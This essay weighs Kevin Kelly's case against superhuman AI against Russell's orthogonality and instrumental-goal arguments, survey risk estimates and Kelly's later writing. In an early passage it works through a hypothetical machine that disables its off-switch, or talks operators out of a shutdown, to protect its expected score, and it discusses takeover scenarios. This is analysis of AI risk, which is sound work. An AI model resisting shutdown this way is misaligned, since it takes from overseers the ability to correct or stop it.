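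Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to drive to addresses divisible by 17 just because engineers make it a better driver. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that it might well understand, but that its objective would give that trouble no weight.

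The other claim is that very different goals call for some of the same steps. Kaura's examples in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* include gaining resources, becoming more competent, staying in existence and resisting changes to one's goals. Writers on AI risk call these *convergent instrumental goals*. Even a machine with no fear of death has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

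Suppose a machine earns 100 points for finishing a task, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its expected score is 90 points. If it can disable the switch with effort worth 2 points, its expected score rises to 98, so it disables the switch. Designers could deduct 20 points for touching the switch, which would reduce the expected score for disabling it to 78, and the machine would leave it alone. But they would also have to think of every other way the machine could avoid a shutdown, such as talking the operators out of it.

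Yann LeCun has argued that AIs won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless we build one in. The example shows why that isn't reassuring enough. But Russell goes too far when he says that such subgoals will follow from *any* objective. A chess program that searches only moves on the board makes no plans involving its power supply. The argument applies to machines that plan ahead in the real world, the kind companies want for long jobs.

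Kelly's earlier answer, that we would reprogram AIs we didn't like, works if the machine can't resist, but it doesn't address Russell's worry about a machine that has both the ability and a reason to resist.

### Which assumptions does it need?

The argument for AI risk includes no claim about how fast the danger will arrive. The claim that AI will take over suddenly, going from harmless to unstoppable before anyone can respond, is more specific and depends on more assumptions.

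| Kelly's assumption | Does AI risk need it? | Does a sudden takeover need it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, exponentially | No | It needs fast growth, but not an exponential curve |
| AI will be a general-purpose intelligence like our own | It needs broad ability, but not a mind like ours | The same |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | No | No |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | It needs some room above the human level | The same |
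| Superintelligence can quickly solve most of our problems | No | It needs quick solutions to the practical problems of taking over |

A machine that overtook us in 2090 after decades of slow improvement could still have the wrong objective, so the first assumption, that AI is improving exponentially, matters only to arguments that AI will overtake us suddenly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can't grow exponentially if it has no single scale. But rapid growth in a few abilities, such as breaking into computers, could still lead to a takeover, and we can measure those abilities separately.

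The second assumption comes closest to something the argument depends on. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and threaten nobody, because arithmetic alone doesn't bring power. If no machine, or group of machines working together, could be good at planning, persuasion and engineering at once, the danger would mostly disappear. Kelly makes a weaker claim, that a generalist will lose to specialists.

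Neither version of the case for AI risk depends on human-like thought or infinite intelligence. Both would fail if humans were already at the limit of intelligence, as Kelly suggests we might be, but machines have passed us in too many fields for that to be a good objection.

The fifth assumption is about solving problems, which is often harder than doing harm. Kelly himself notes in *Protopia*, a 2026 post on The Technium, that destroying a skyscraper takes far less energy than building one. An AI that had to wait years for the results of cancer trials might need much less time to sabotage a power grid, so slow experiments are a better reason to doubt rapid cures than rapid harm.

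Kelly has a stronger case against a sudden takeover. An AI that got rid of people before it had robots to run the power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. Building those robots takes materials, factories and time, no matter how intelligent the AI is.

### Felten's remark

Within weeks or months of the essay, Felten wrote on Princeton CITP's site that superintelligence could exist even if all five assumptions were false and all five counter-claims true. He argued that it needn't be human, unlimited or like us, because "it only needs to outperform us".

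Felten's reply is correct about the five numbered counter-claims, but it doesn't fully answer the essay because it addresses only those sentences and not the text under them. For example, Kelly's fourth counter-claim is only that the dimensions of intelligence aren't infinite, which is compatible with superintelligence. In the text below it, however, he suggests that humans may be at the maximum, which is incompatible with superintelligence. Readers who found that text persuasive would need a further reply.

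Kelly could also answer that he introduced the five as assumptions behind a superhuman intelligence "arising soon". How soon and how quickly the danger would develop do depend on some of them, and Felten's own forecast that AI will overtake humans gradually supports this answer.

How quickly AI improves matters a great deal. Suppose testers take six months to find a serious fault in a new model. If the company releases a better model once a year, it can fix the fault before the next release. If it releases one every six weeks, four newer models will be in use before anyone finds the fault.

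But slowness helps only if people can find the fault and are willing to act on it. Russell gives the example of social-media algorithms, which were supposed to increase clicks and learned to do it by changing what users wanted. This happened in public over several years, and the companies kept using the algorithms. So a slow rise in machine ability would weaken the argument that AI could take over suddenly, but it wouldn't show that people would keep control.

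### Is it a myth?

On The Technium, Kelly argues that if the expectation of a takeover depends on five assumptions without evidence, it is "more akin to a religious belief". By the end, he calls the takeover "highly unlikely". A lack of evidence for something can make it less likely, but how much less depends on whether we should have expected to see evidence by now. In odds, the rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of seeing no evidence if it is true) / (chance of seeing no evidence if it is false)

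Suppose someone initially gives a belief a 20 per cent chance of being true, and would certainly find no evidence for it if it were false. If a true belief had a 95 per cent chance of producing evidence by now, finding none lowers the probability that it is true to about 1 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance of producing evidence, the probability falls only to about 18 per cent.

If superhuman AI had been five years away in 2017, there should have been visible signs of it. Their absence made Kelly's complaint fair against people who said "soon", but it gave him little reason to call the whole idea unlikely, because AI that would arrive later in the century didn't have to show any signs by then. He also offered positive evidence for his counter-claims, and his case is stronger where he relies on it.

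Talk of superintelligence does resemble religion. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, compares it to Marxism and fascism, which the political philosopher Eric Voegelin saw as attempts to bring about the last judgement within ordinary history. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complains about technology "prophets" who call god-like AI inevitable and offer themselves as humanity's only protectors.

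None of this shows whether such a machine is possible. People who warned of nuclear war also spoke of the end of the world, and a small group of initiates really had built the bomb. But the resemblance does affect how far to trust the believers. If people are drawn to stories of heaven and hell whatever the evidence, then agreement among nine believers on a panel is weaker evidence than it seems. Russell's argument about objectives doesn't rely on anyone's authority, so readers can check it for themselves.

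The cargo cult is a poor comparison for AI risk in particular. The islanders Kelly describes were waiting for goods, so they resemble people who expect AI to deliver abundance more than people trying to prevent a disaster. The islanders also could not make aircraft, while AI companies are trying to build what they predict. Kelly's history is also questionable, since most of the movements that anthropologists have called cargo cults were in Melanesia, not Micronesia, and some began before the Second World War.

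Someone who fully accepts the charge may still want to restrain AI companies. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport thinks the laboratories are trying to summon an "AI messiah" and calls for intervention because this pursuit leads to reckless experiments.

### Two asteroids

Kelly calls superhuman AI a remote but possible threat to our existence, "worthy of considering", and supports work on friendly AI. He compares it to an asteroid strike. He says we should support the B612 Foundation, which works on protecting the Earth from asteroids, but shouldn't let the risk of a strike determine our policies on climate change, space travel or city planning.

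He gives no number for either risk. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across had about a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. The figures for AI come from surveys of people's opinions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and included a question about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years.

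| Event | Typical estimate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 1–10 km hits the Earth within a century | 0.0008% | 1 in 120,000 |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.38% | 1 in 260 |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (AI experts in the tournament) | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| AI causes extinction or similar within 100 years (AI researchers) | 5% | 1 in 20 |

Some people inside the companies give higher estimates. Gilman reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction *this decade* above 10 per cent, and that Dario Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which needn't mean extinction.

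These numbers come from different kinds of evidence. Astronomers get theirs by counting craters, finding asteroids with telescopes and calculating their orbits. They have found nearly all the large ones nearby, which is why the figure for the next century is so low. The AI figures are personal estimates, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. The survey answers also conflict. The typical answer was 5 per cent when respondents were asked about extinction or a similar loss of power from AI in general, but 10 per cent when different respondents were asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part. Gilman also repeats a critic's joke about where Hubinger's figure came from.

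Kelly could reasonably refuse to base policy on such numbers, but they would have to be far too high for his comparison to hold. Someone who gave the superforecasters only a 5 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise saw no risk, would still put the danger at about 1 in 5,300. That is more than 20 times the chance of the asteroid, which might not kill everyone. The same calculation could make any prophecy of doom look urgent, so it is worth doing only where there is a believable account of how the disaster would happen.

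A bigger problem with comparing AI risk to asteroid risk is that decisions about AI research and development change the risk from AI. City planners can ignore asteroids because nothing they build makes an impact more likely. Asking AI policymakers to set AI risk aside is more like asking nuclear engineers to leave meltdowns to someone else. Kelly's position is more defensible if he means only that fear of a takeover shouldn't decide how we regulate AI used in hiring or medical scans.

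Russell uses the example of an asteroid to argue for preparing early. If we found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, we wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long a solution would take. He was answering Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

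Russell's asteroid analogy answers Ng, who said the danger was far away, but not Kelly, who said it was unlikely, because the asteroid is certain to hit. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, comes a little closer to answering Kelly by saying that an intelligence able to marginalise humanity is as plausible as human evolution. That is a reason to think such an intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how likely it is.

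A real asteroid is a better comparison for the disagreement. In early 2025, astronomers calculated that 2024 YR4, a rock big enough to destroy a city, might hit the Earth in 2032. An international warning network issued an alert when the chance passed 1 per cent, its standard threshold. The chance peaked at about 3 per cent, and within about a week more observations had reduced it to almost nothing. Astronomers acted on a small probability and had a reliable way to find out more. Typical estimates for AI are also a few per cent, but nobody has a comparable way to settle the question.

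### What has Kelly said since?

Kelly wrote a short memo in November 2024 and published it on The Technium in August 2025 as *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, saying he thought it still held up. He repeats that there will be many AIs, not a single one that runs the world, and that only the inputs are growing exponentially. "We have time," he writes. He accuses "doomers" of wanting to regulate harms we can imagine instead of real ones, and says the real harms so far are "almost nil".

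If we should act only after real harm has occurred, nobody should track asteroids, since none has killed large numbers of people in recorded history. Yet in *Protopia* Kelly supports asteroid tracking and nuclear monitoring, and says we create many inventions to avoid disasters we can imagine. Waiting for real harm makes sense when people can learn from it and recover, but they couldn't do either after an extinction.

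Kelly has since conceded more about what machines can do. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), a post on The Technium, he writes that the book-smartness of language models already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans", but that they lack a good sense of the physical world and can't learn continuously. In another 2026 post, *Conscious or Not*, he describes machines as "smarter than we are in some ways". This is mostly a change of vocabulary, since he had always allowed that machines could beat us at particular things, but it is odd given that he had called "smarter than humans" meaningless.

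Kelly has also found that AI's efficiency, and not only its inputs, improves exponentially. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, he says the computing needed for a given level of ability has halved about every eight months, and that with better chips the cost halves every six or seven. If the cost halved every 6.5 months for ten years, it would fall by a factor of about 360,000, and a model that costs half a billion dollars to train today would cost about $1,400. He welcomes this because he would rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four. Such a fall in cost would also make it very hard to keep dangerous systems away from anyone.

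Kelly now says more about AI's goals than he did in 2017. He thinks there is a good chance that real alignment will require a theory of intelligence, and describes current methods as unscientific trial and error. In *AIs Want to Be Honest*, he suggests that language models have a bias towards truth but warns that this isn't a bias towards good, since a perfectly truthful model would explain how to build a biological weapon. This warning is close to the orthogonality thesis. When he asked Anthropic's Claude whether it could be evil, part of its answer was "The harm that comes from being very capable and slightly wrong," which is also the subject of Russell's argument.

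In *Swarm Intelligence*, Kelly still imagines a future of many minds, with AI in fifty years made up of countless small systems that nobody notices. He expects that no institution will be able to control the whole swarm, and admits that we have no practical way to assign blame when interactions between AIs cause harm. He proposes to manage the swarm like a garden, with fences, permissions and constant intervention. People could lose control of such a system even if no single machine were superhuman, so having many minds doesn't remove the danger.

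Kelly still likens belief in superhuman AI to religion. In the interview that Gilman published in September 2026, Kelly laughs at the idea that AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, with "nothing in between". But many of the people he is talking about do expect something in between. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

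Kelly also told Gilman that a singularity is visible only in retrospect, and gave language as an example that nobody noticed at the time. If so, the lack of visible signs in 2017 was weak evidence that no singularity was coming. He now seems more willing to accept that sort of uncertainty. *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, published on The Technium, predicts that everyone's current theory of intelligence, including his own, will turn out to be "profoundly wrong".
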